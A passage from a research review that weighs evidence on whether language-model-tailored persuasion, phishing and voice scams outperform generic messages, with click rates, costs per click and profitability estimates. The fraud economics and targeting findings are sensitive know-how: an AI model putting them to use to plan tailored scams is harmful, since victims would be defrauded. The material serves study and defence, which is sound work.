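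These experiments tested whether style matters on average, without fitting the style to the person. A matched style might still work where a single style for everyone fails. Earlier work cited by Genç and colleagues gives some reason to think so. It found that the best strategy for a fundraising chatbot depended on the user's personality.

Wei and colleagues came closer to tailoring persuasion to individuals, though they used signals from people's bodies instead of their writing. Twenty-four people wore headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot argued against opinions they held. In some conversations, the chatbot received these signals and instructions to guess the person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive version 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, against 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over the whole study, people moved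 towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of 46 ordinary ones. The sample was small. The ordinary chatbot also had no instructions to adapt, so the advantage may have come from those instructions or from the adaptive chatbot's more assertive tone, rather than from reading people's emotions correctly.

None of these studies tested the use of a style profile in a deceptive campaign. The work on describing and imitating writers did not measure whether anyone was deceived, and the fundraising experiment did not profile its participants' writing. Lermen and colleagues mention personalised scams only as a possible use of their method. In the companies' reports, offenders who tailored messages to individuals seem to have relied mainly on career details, personal vulnerabilities and regional dialect rather than on how each target wrote.

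### Whether the errors matter

Much of this is arguably too noisy to use. A personality guess that is right 59% of the time is a poor basis for a letter to one person, and even a good demographic guess will sometimes lead to mistakes, such as an email to a widow about her husband's birthday. The usual reply is that errors do attackers almost no harm, because a fraudster who writes to 100,000 people can be wrong about most of them and still succeed.

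That reply assumes that a message based on a wrong guess does no worse than a generic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generic message fools 10 people in 1,000, a well-fitted one fools 14, and a badly fitted one fools 5 because it seems odd. The fraudster then has to guess right more than 56% of the time for tailored messages to fool more people than generic ones. Guessing personality from Facebook posts would raise the total from 10 victims to just over 10. With guesses from ordinary assistant chats, it would fall slightly below 10. If the fraudster could guess locations as accurately as GPT-4 did on Reddit, the total would rise to nearly 13.

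An attacker can improve these odds by tailoring messages only when the evidence is strong and sending everyone else the generic version. For example, if the attacker guessed that someone was extraverted only for the highest-scoring tenth of people, about 70% of those guesses would be right. The re-identification systems also allow this, because they can give no answer or attach a useful estimate of confidence. Noise is therefore less of an obstacle to mass fraud than the average accuracy suggests, provided that a good fit improves the message. Even then, tailoring to personality might help little. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a model wrote ads for particular personalities about as well as human experts did, but a well-written ad doesn't help if it goes to the wrong person.

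Mistakes matter more when there are few targets. An intelligence officer who wants to recruit a particular official may get only one chance to make contact, and a wrong guess about what the official resents could make the official suspicious. The officer therefore has good reason to pay a person to check the model's guesses, and to rely on a public job history before a personality score.

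## Whether tailored messages persuade better than general ones

A profile helps a persuader only if it changes which message the persuader should send. Suppose an operator has two arguments against military aid, one about closed hospital wards and one about fuel prices. If the ward argument works better on everyone, the operator can send it to Ana, the fictional retired nurse, without knowing anything about her. Tailoring helps only if the fuel argument works better on some people and the operator can tell who they are.

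### How much tailoring can add

Let *t*(*m*, *x*) be the effect of message *m* on people with profile *x*, such as the number of points by which it moves their opinion on a 100-point scale. The best general message is the one with the highest average effect across everybody. A perfect tailorer would instead pick the best message for each profile. If E stands for the average over the whole population, the most that tailoring can add is:

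E[max over *m* of *t*(*m*, *x*)] − max over *m* of E[*t*(*m*, *x*)]

Suppose half the population worries about hospitals and half about fuel. Suppose also that an argument about either issue moves the people who worry about it by 4 points and the other half by 2.

| What the operator sends | Effect on the hospital half | Effect on the fuel half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward argument to everyone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
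| Fuel argument to everyone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The right argument to each person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The argument that a 70%-accurate profile suggests | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The last row is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, so a profile that is right 70% of the time gives the operator less than half of the possible one-point gain over a general message. When GPT-4 scored people's personalities from their Facebook posts, it put them on the correct side of average about 59% of the time. At that accuracy the operator would get 3.18 points, compared with 3 from either general message or from choosing between the tailored messages by coin toss.

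Tailoring gains nothing when the same message works best for everyone, even if some people are much easier to persuade than others. Suppose the ward argument moved one half by 6 points and the other by 3, while the fuel argument moved them by 4 and 2. The ward argument would be the better choice for both halves, so the formula would give zero. Much research on political messages points this way. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reviews studies in which messages moved different groups in broadly similar ways. It also cites an earlier project that found a gain from microtargeting on some issues. That project's researchers first tested messages on people, then used the results to choose which message to send to whom. A language model that has only a description of the target must predict what will work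 without such results.

### Experiments that found a gain

By late 2025, researchers had run many experiments on machine-written persuasion but few on tailoring. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

Early results gave some support to tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with a total of 1,788 people. The researchers gave GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations old, a short description of a trait and asked for an advert or appeal to suit it. Extraverts tended to prefer the phone advert written for extraverts, and people who cared most about fairness tended to prefer the climate speech that stressed it. The researchers found no such match for agreeableness. Overall, 20 of the 33 effects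 they tested were statistically significant.

In most of these studies, though, people compared a message that suited them with one written for somebody else. Matz and colleagues tested tailored messages against general ones only in their last study. They already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each person an advert fitted to their most unusual trait. People who saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. For a pair of trainers, the difference was about $5 and could have been due to chance. Participants did not have to buy either product. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also reported that political adverts seemed more persuasive to people whose personality they matched.

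The most cited result comes from debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans spend ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party affiliation. The researchers asked participants for their opinion before and after, and calculated the odds that they ended up closer to the opponent's side. The baseline was debates between two people in which the opponent received no personal details.

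| Opponent | Change in the odds from the baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure therefore compares GPT-4 using personal details with a human who had none, so it combines the effect of replacing a person with a machine and the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the effect of tailoring, giving odds about 49% higher for GPT-4 with the details than without. Salvi and colleagues also tested this difference and found it only just significant (*P* = 0.04), with 150 debates of each kind.

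Higher odds also don't mean that proportionally more people change their minds. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have reached a certain level of agreement with their opponent, raising the odds by 49% would bring that number to 39, and raising them by 81.2% would bring it to 44.

Later papers have not always made the comparison clear. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) says that personalisation raises the odds by 81.2% over a persuader without personal data, but omits that this persuader was human, so a reader would naturally credit the whole gain to tailoring. Wei and colleagues more accurately report that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information.

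Other details of the experiment make the result harder to apply elsewhere. Arguing for a side tended to make people more committed to it in every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, so part of that model's advantage came from avoiding this reaction. On the topics where opinions were strongest, its advantage over the human baseline was not statistically significant. Participants also recognised GPT-4 as a machine about three times in four, whereas a propagandist posing as a neighbour would need to go undetected.

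Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary arguments. They suspect the model used the personal details to choose which issues to raise. If so, the benefit came from picking relevant arguments and owed little to matching the person's writing style.

### Experiments that found little or none

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger test, with 8,587 people and four American political issues. GPT-4 wrote the messages, each about 200 words long. Some people got a general message, some got one fitted to up to nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion and party, and some got one fitted to attributes they did not have. The table shows the change in support for each position, in percentage points, compared with people who saw no persuasive message.

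| Issue | General message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The average difference between the general and the correctly tailored messages could have been due to chance, but on China and NATO the general message was significantly more persuasive. On digital privacy, where tailoring looks most effective, messages tailored to the wrong person worked just as well as those tailored to the right one, so a good fit can't explain the result. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to made no clear difference.

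Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments, each with about 1,850 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about teachers bringing their own social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways: a single general message, a single tailored message, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Most of the four approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The general message did about as well as the tailored message and the argument, and often better than the interview, although the researchers had expected it to do worst. They calculate that the experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 points or more.

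They analysed GPT-4's texts and found much the same core arguments under all four approaches. They wanted this so that the conditions would differ only in approach, but it also means that tailoring changed the presentation more than the argument. If Salvi and colleagues are right that a profile helps by suggesting different issues, it had little chance to help that way in this experiment.

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. They tested three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's starting opinion and written explanation of it. In the other two, they used this information and nine demographic and political facts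 to train either the model itself or a second model that chose among its draft replies.

Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to an average effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The gain was probably real (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), but no single method added more than 1 point, and other changes increased persuasion much more.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
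|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the best of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently | 3.50 |

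Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personal information as evidence that people don't differ much in which messages move them. In the two-group example, if the average effect is 8.5 points and perfect tailoring adds 0.43, the right message moves people by 8.93 points and the wrong one by 8.07. But if the model picked the right message only 70% of the time, the same gain would imply effects of about 9.6 and 7.4. The small gain could therefore mean that people respond alike or that the model is poor at telling them apart, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

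The evidence from real elections is mixed. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Poland, they also tested a version that did not personalise its arguments. People who talked to the personalising model backing Rafał Trzaskowski became 9.5 points more likely to say they would vote for him, and the one backing Karol Nawrocki gained him 6.3 points. Neither effect was significantly different when the model did not personalise.

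Personalisation did seem to matter for turnout among Trzaskowski's existing supporters. The personalised model raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and Lin and colleagues estimated that removing personalisation weakened this effect by 5.2 points, which would cancel it entirely. But the estimate is imprecise, and the personalised model did not raise the stated likelihood of voting among Nawrocki's supporters.

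### Tests with money and real adverts

In most of these experiments, people only had to state an opinion. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants decided whether to give away money. Each read six short social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

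In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise significantly more in donations than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The average gain over a general post was about a quarter of a cent.

Caffier and colleagues used the same machine-written posts both times but changed the human writers. The first group were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. The second were ordinary Americans, each writing for people like themselves. The human posts may therefore account for some of the new gain, although the data did not show that tailoring worked differently for the two kinds of author. Readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and general posts almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

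Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can make it less persuasive. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's mismatched posts scored only 4.55 for persuasiveness, while the human writers' mismatched posts scored about the same as their other posts. The model may have tailored its text more heavily, which made a poor fit easier to notice.

The donations also show how accurate a profile would have to be for tailored messages to do better than general ones. The break-even accuracy is (general − mismatched) ÷ (matched − mismatched). For the second experiment, this is 0.1 ÷ 2.7, or about 4%, so almost any guess would have been accurate enough. In Hackenburg and Margetts's averages, even correctly tailored messages did worse than general ones, so no level of accuracy would have been enough.

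Few tests have taken place outside the laboratory. In one, researchers posted personalised machine-written comments on Reddit. In another, *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that promoted a travel article to women, men, young adults and people over 55 in Britain. Language models wrote a general version and three tailored ones for each group. One tailored version adapted the tone, another added themes that might interest the group, and the third emphasised suitable details from the article.

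None of the three kinds of tailoring reliably raised engagement, the share of people who liked, shared, saved or otherwise interacted with the advert. In the test on people over 55, 19% engaged with the general advert and 14% with the one whose tone was tailored to them. Among women, 21% engaged with the general advert and 27% with the one in a tone tailored to them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

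Meta divided the audience at random, but within each part its software chose the people it expected to respond. The test was therefore not a true randomised experiment, and its results reflect both the advert and the software's choice of people. Each version also reached only about 500 to 800 people in each group, so the test could have missed a gain of a few points. Even so, it shows roughly the results an advertiser using these methods would have got.

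The tailored text also changed who saw the adverts. El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta choose the audience for some adverts. Men made up 63% of the people reached when the adverts had no text, and 54% when the text had a tone aimed at women. But two of the three versions written for people over 55 cut that group's share of the audience from 14% to 8%. An operator who wrote an advert for people over 55 could therefore make them less likely to see it.

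### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree about whether the experiments used the right kind of profile. Teeny and Matz, two of the psychologists behind the early studies, argued in response to Hackenburg and Margetts's result that simple demographic facts were a poor basis for tailoring and that psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that age, sex, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get these facts more easily than personality scores. But they agreed that richer data might help and that their result did not rule out a gain from other methods.

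The larger British experiment makes the psychologists' explanation less convincing, because its models had access to each person's reasons for their opinion and still gained less than a point. Salvi and colleagues, however, found a gain using only six demographic facts. Neither experiment tested personality, so a well-measured trait might still be useful. But an operator would usually have to infer that trait from someone's writing, and wrong guesses would remove much of the benefit.

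A model may also use a good profile badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have lacked accurate information about what each group believed. Or its training may have pushed it towards the most common view within a group, so that it wrote to all Democrats as if they thought alike. Readers may find such messages stereotyped or off-putting.

The advantage of tailoring also depends on how strong the general message is. In the debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its points carefully, and a profile may have helped it choose. A 200-word general message has room for both the ward argument and the fuel argument, and each reader can respond to the one they care about, so it already has some of the benefit of tailoring. A chatbot without a profile can also learn what someone cares about from their replies, which may be one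 reason why adding personal information to a conversation made so little difference.

The findings disagree partly because researchers measured different things. Tailoring looked best when people rated adverts or said what they would pay. In one of their studies, however, Matz and colleagues found that people rated matching messages as more effective but were not significantly more willing to pay for the product or donate to the politician.

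Ratings can also mislead in the other direction. El Fraihi and colleagues showed their adverts to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often chose the general advert as the most appealing, although it had done no better online. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the advert with the adapted tone, which had reduced engagement in their age group.

The measures closest to a change of mind or behaviour mostly showed small gains from tailoring or none. The debates are the main exception, but they were a fairly small test, and small experiments that find a significant effect often overestimate it. The British estimate of about half a point deserves more weight for political opinions. Such a gain might still be worthwhile for a large campaign, since it would slightly lower the cost per persuaded voter.

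These results favour the cheap-labour view over the new-threat view. GPT-4 argued about as well as the human debaters even without personal details, and in both donation experiments GPT-4.5's posts raised more money than the human ones, although none of the human writers were professional fundraisers. The models' clearest advantage was writing good general messages at almost no cost. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at working out what will persuade a particular person, but they may also write better general messages, which tailored messages would then have to outperform.

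The experiments tailored messages to people's traits and opinions. None tested a false message built around an event in one person's life, such as Ana's bereavement, which might be more useful to a fraudster than any trait. The participants were paid volunteers or people scrolling past an advert, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

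### More persuasive but less accurate

The British experiment also suggests an alternative to tailoring, which is to fill the conversation with claims that a fact-checker could test. The models were most persuasive when they did this, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models instructed to provide information were more persuasive than those instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The instruction to make moral appeals also worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

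Lin and colleagues found something similar in Canada. A conversation in favour of Pierre Poilievre made people 7.2 points more likely to say they would vote for him, but only 2.5 points when the model had instructions to avoid facts and evidence.

Changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

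The researchers then estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and use of personal information would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation is that a model runs out of solid evidence as it tries to produce more claims, and starts making inaccurate ones.

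Unlike a dishonest campaign, an honest one must therefore choose between checking every claim, which means giving up some of the volume that makes a model persuasive, and risking misleading people by accident. Telling the model to be truthful may not solve the problem. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the British and election experiments, point out that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, even when they were explicitly told to stay truthful.

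People whom no AI company supervises can also use these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. Together, the two models were at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

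## Whether tailored phishing fools more people

A phishing email only has to seem real until the recipient clicks a link, so tailoring might help fraudsters more than it helps propagandists. Researchers can also measure its effect more directly, by counting clicks instead of asking people their opinions.

### A test on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted the 7,741 employees of a German university with simulated phishing emails in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, the largest field experiment of its kind. They wanted to know what an attacker could do with only a list of email addresses. A program searched the web for each address and read the first five results. One language model picked out the information about the target, another turned it into a profile, and a third chose a suitable invented sender and wrote the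 email. Most of the emails were about academic life, such as conference invitations and requests to collaborate. All the models were open and ran on the researchers' own hardware.

The searches found information about 4,010 people, and the models wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of them. A senior security researcher wrote to another 100, whom the team picked at random, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The remaining 600 got a generic email, as did the 3,731 people the searches had found nothing about. Half of the generic emails were a password-reset message based on the university's earlier phishing training. The other half were an invitation, written by GPT-4o, to a survey about communication at the university.

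| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by language models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by the expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The university required the researchers to warn its staff, so a week before the first phishing emails went out, everyone received an announcement of phishing training, with learning materials and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. This probably lowered the click rates, since an earlier experiment had found that people click more when nobody has warned them. But the university's spam filter had an exception for the researchers' server, while a real attacker's emails would have to get past the filter. These conditions applied to all four kinds of email, so they probably distort the click rates more than the comparisons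 between the kinds. However, staff may have found the password-reset message especially easy to spot, because it resembled emails from earlier training.

### A fairer comparison

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by language models almost triples the click rate. But 86% of the generic emails went to people with no public profile, who may differ from the rest in other ways. Some may hardly have used their accounts, for example. People without profiles clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails that reached them, compared with 5.9% for people with profiles. The paper has an appendix with enough detail to compare tailored and generic emails among people with profiles only.

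| Length of the target's profile | Clicked on the model's tailored email | Clicked on a generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 1.2 |
| All | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) | 1.8 |

This report gives the overall click rate for tailored emails as 10.4%, not the published 10.0%, because the published figure includes emails that never arrived and the published generic rates do not. The models' tailored emails were clicked about 1.8 times as often as generic ones. That estimate is based on only 32 clicks on generic emails, and its 95% confidence interval is about 1.25 to 2.5. If the tailored emails are compared only with GPT-4o's generic email, which 6.8% of people with profiles clicked on, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the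 difference is not quite statistically significant (*P* ≈ 0.06).

Two other ratios have appeared. The preprint gives 2.74, the click rate for all tailored emails, including the expert's, divided by the rate for all generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4 without showing the calculation. Dividing 10.0% by 4.1% would give 2.4, with the same mismatch between the groups. But the paper also uses 2.4 for the expert's advantage over the models, so the announcement may give that ratio by mistake.

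Even the ratio of 1.8 may not measure how much it helps to tailor an email to its recipient. The tailored emails were mostly about conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. An academic might have opened a generic conference invitation too. To find out, the researchers would have had to send some people an email tailored to a colleague, as the donation experiments did with posts that fitted a different reader. The phishing researchers also used only one text for each kind of generic email, so a better or worse one could have changed the result.

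The comparison with the expert is more reliable in one respect, because the expert wrote to a random sample of people with profiles and used the same invented senders. The expert's emails got more than twice as many clicks as the models'. But the expert was one person who wrote 100 emails, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general, and even that person's long-run click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

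### Why long profiles did worst

People with the longest profiles were about half as likely to click on a tailored email as others with a profile. It seems more likely that something was wrong with their tailored emails than that they were much more careful in general, because they clicked on generic emails nearly as often as the others, although ten clicks are too few to be sure.

Czybik and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the words in the source material, the profiles and the emails. When the models had little material, they tended to copy it, and the emails stayed close to a few known facts. With more material, the models paraphrased and drifted off the subject. However, the differences between the emails seem too small to explain why the click rate halved. A typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for shorter ones. In the long-profile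 group, 70% of emails shared almost none of the profile's main words, compared with 65% in the short-profile group.

Errors may be part of the explanation. The researchers measured each profile's length but not its accuracy, and they noticed that some profiles mixed up people with similar names. When an email uses more details, there are more chances for an error. If each detail has a 90% chance of being right, an email with two details is entirely correct 81% of the time, but one with five is entirely correct only 59% of the time.

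Readers do notice such mistakes. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails. The participants knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each one.

| What GPT-4o knew about the recipient | Recipients who said they would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
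| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the emails with the most detail did clearly better than those that mentioned just the workplace. When participants explained their choices, about two-thirds of their comments on personal details were positive and a third negative. Many of the negative comments were about details that GPT-4o had got wrong or left vague. For example, one email told a participant who never used lesson plans to bring them. Other participants said a real colleague would have phoned or used the office chat.

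These participants were only predicting their own behaviour, in a survey they knew was about phishing, so their answers don't show how many would have clicked. But they had supplied the facts themselves, whereas a web search may turn up an old job or another person with the same name. The two studies suggest that one or two correct facts help an attacker more than a long profile of doubtful quality. If so, an attacker would need only the few posts that Ana, the fictional retired nurse, wrote about her ward and her walking club.

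The recipients may also explain part of the difference. People with long public profiles at a university are often senior academics, who probably get many unwanted conference invitations and may have learned to delete them. The field study can't separate this effect from faults in the emails, because the researchers collected no information about staff members' jobs or ages.

### Why a smaller experiment found much higher rates

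Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. GPT-4o searched the web for information about the targets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tailored emails.

| Kind of email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
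| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The participants had volunteered to receive "targeted marketing emails" for a $5 gift card or donation, so they expected messages from strangers and had some reason to open them. The German university staff, by contrast, had just received a warning. The participants had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the program find the right person. Its profiles were accurate and detailed enough 88% of the time. For these reasons, 54% is a poor estimate of what a fraudster would achieve with a list of strangers.

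The tie between the automated emails and the experts' is also uncertain. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 36% to 71%. A formatting mistake changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those got a click. That leaves about 5 clicks from the 13 expert emails without the mistake, or 38%.

The experts had not closely tailored their emails to individuals either. The emails described a research project spanning several disciplines, to appeal to people in many fields. The experiment therefore compared machine-written emails about each person's own work with a human message meant for a whole group, and found no difference. The persuasion experiments often gave a similar result when they compared a tailored message with a strong general one. The gap between 12% and 54% can't be attributed to tailoring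 alone, because the adapted spam also differed from the other emails in subject and quality.

Language models seem to have become better at writing phishing emails. In an earlier test with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) found click rates of 30–44% for GPT-4's emails and 69–79% for emails that people wrote by following a set of psychological rules. But the experts' click rate was also much lower in the later test, so the models' improvement explains only part of how they caught up.

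In the German study, the models did much worse than the expert, perhaps because they were small. Czybik and colleagues chose models that an attacker could run privately. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. A fraudster using a leading model of late 2026 would probably do better than either experiment suggests, but neither shows how much better.

### What a click costs

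Czybik and colleagues put the budget for all 3,310 tailored emails at $150. The emails drew 330 clicks, so each click cost about 45 cents. Their more detailed breakdown gives about 3 cents per email, which would lower the cost to 30 cents a click. The expert needed 700 minutes to write 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or one every 29 minutes. At $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as the average wage worldwide, each click would cost $1.09 in labor. At the average American wage of $34.55, it would cost $16.80.

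The chatbot is therefore cheaper but less effective than an expert. But a fraudster could also send everyone the same generic email, which costs almost nothing to write. Among people with profiles, tailoring 100 emails cost about $3 and added about 4.5 clicks, or 66 cents for each extra click.

Whether an extra click is worth 66 cents depends on how many clicks lead to a payment, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Heiding and colleagues borrowed figures from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks end in a sale, with a median of 2.35%. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136. A click would then be worth 82 cents at the low end, $3.20 at the median and $10.74 at the high end. Tailoring would pay in all three cases, but only just at the low end.

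A fraudster with an endless supply of addresses might still do better with generic emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that each email costs about one cent to send, because senders have to keep buying new web domains. At a click rate of 5.9%, each click on a generic email would then cost about 17 cents. Tailoring makes more sense when the list of targets is short and the fraudster wants to fool as many of them as possible, as in an attack on one company.

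Heiding and colleagues also calculated how many people an attacker would have to target before an automated system became more profitable than an ordinary job at the average world wage. They assumed the system would cost $16,120 to develop and used their own click rate of 54%. The calculation is much less favourable to the attacker with the German study's rate of 10.4%.

| Share of clicks that bring in money | Targets needed at a 54% click rate | Targets needed at a 10.4% click rate |
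|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | About 15,700 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | About 66,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never profitable |

These results support the cheap-labour view better than the new-threat view. In the field, machine-written emails did better than generic ones but not better than those written by a skilled person, and their main advantage was that they were cheap enough to send by the thousand. The sceptics' prediction that tailored emails would do no better than generic ones looks wrong for phishing as a whole, although tailored emails did only slightly better among the people with the longest profiles.

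### Older people and phone calls

Fraudsters often target older people, but there is less evidence about how well machine-written phishing works on them. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 108 volunteers from two Californian organisations for older people one to three machine-written phishing emails each, 268 in total. Twelve people (11%) clicked on at least one, which works out at about 4.5% of the emails sent.

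The emails followed templates and were not tailored to individuals. Heiding and Lermen also had no younger group and no human-written emails for comparison. Their result shows that untailored machine-written phishing fools some older people, but not whether age makes people more vulnerable or whether tailoring would fool more people. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual.

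*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that could carry out vishing, or voice phishing, by making fraudulent phone calls without a human caller. It turned the other person's speech into text, passed this to GPT-4 Turbo and read out the reply in a synthetic voice. The researchers paid 240 people to play the secretary of an invented company and take three calls, one of which was an attempt to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

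Overall, 52% of participants gave the information away. The rate was 77% among those with no warning, and 33% among those who knew that the company had suffered similar attacks and that they had to protect its information. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. A few clicks in the German study cost about as much, but a click only brought someone to a web page.

The secrets were fictitious, however, so the participants had nothing to lose by revealing them, and trying to play a secretary well may have made them too helpful. The system also had no information about the participants except their names. The experiment shows that a machine can hold this kind of conversation, but it doesn't test whether a profile of the target would make the call more convincing.

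Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) compared machine callers with human ones in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They surveyed 4,100 American adults, who heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. In their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, they report an overall compliance rate of 16.5% across five types of scam. When the caller posed as a relative in distress, up to 36% of people said they would or might do as the caller asked.

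People judging a recording don't feel the panic of a real call, but they also have no money at stake, so the true rates could be higher or lower. If machines are only as persuasive as human callers, the danger comes from the number of calls they can make. Neither study covers frauds in which the caller spends weeks winning the target's affection.

### What offenders have tried

Some offenders have used much the same method as the experiments. In an operation that OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", a user targeting US officials asked ChatGPT for a recruitment email based on someone's LinkedIn profile. OpenAI saw only the drafting, so it is unknown whether any official received an email, replied or passed on information.

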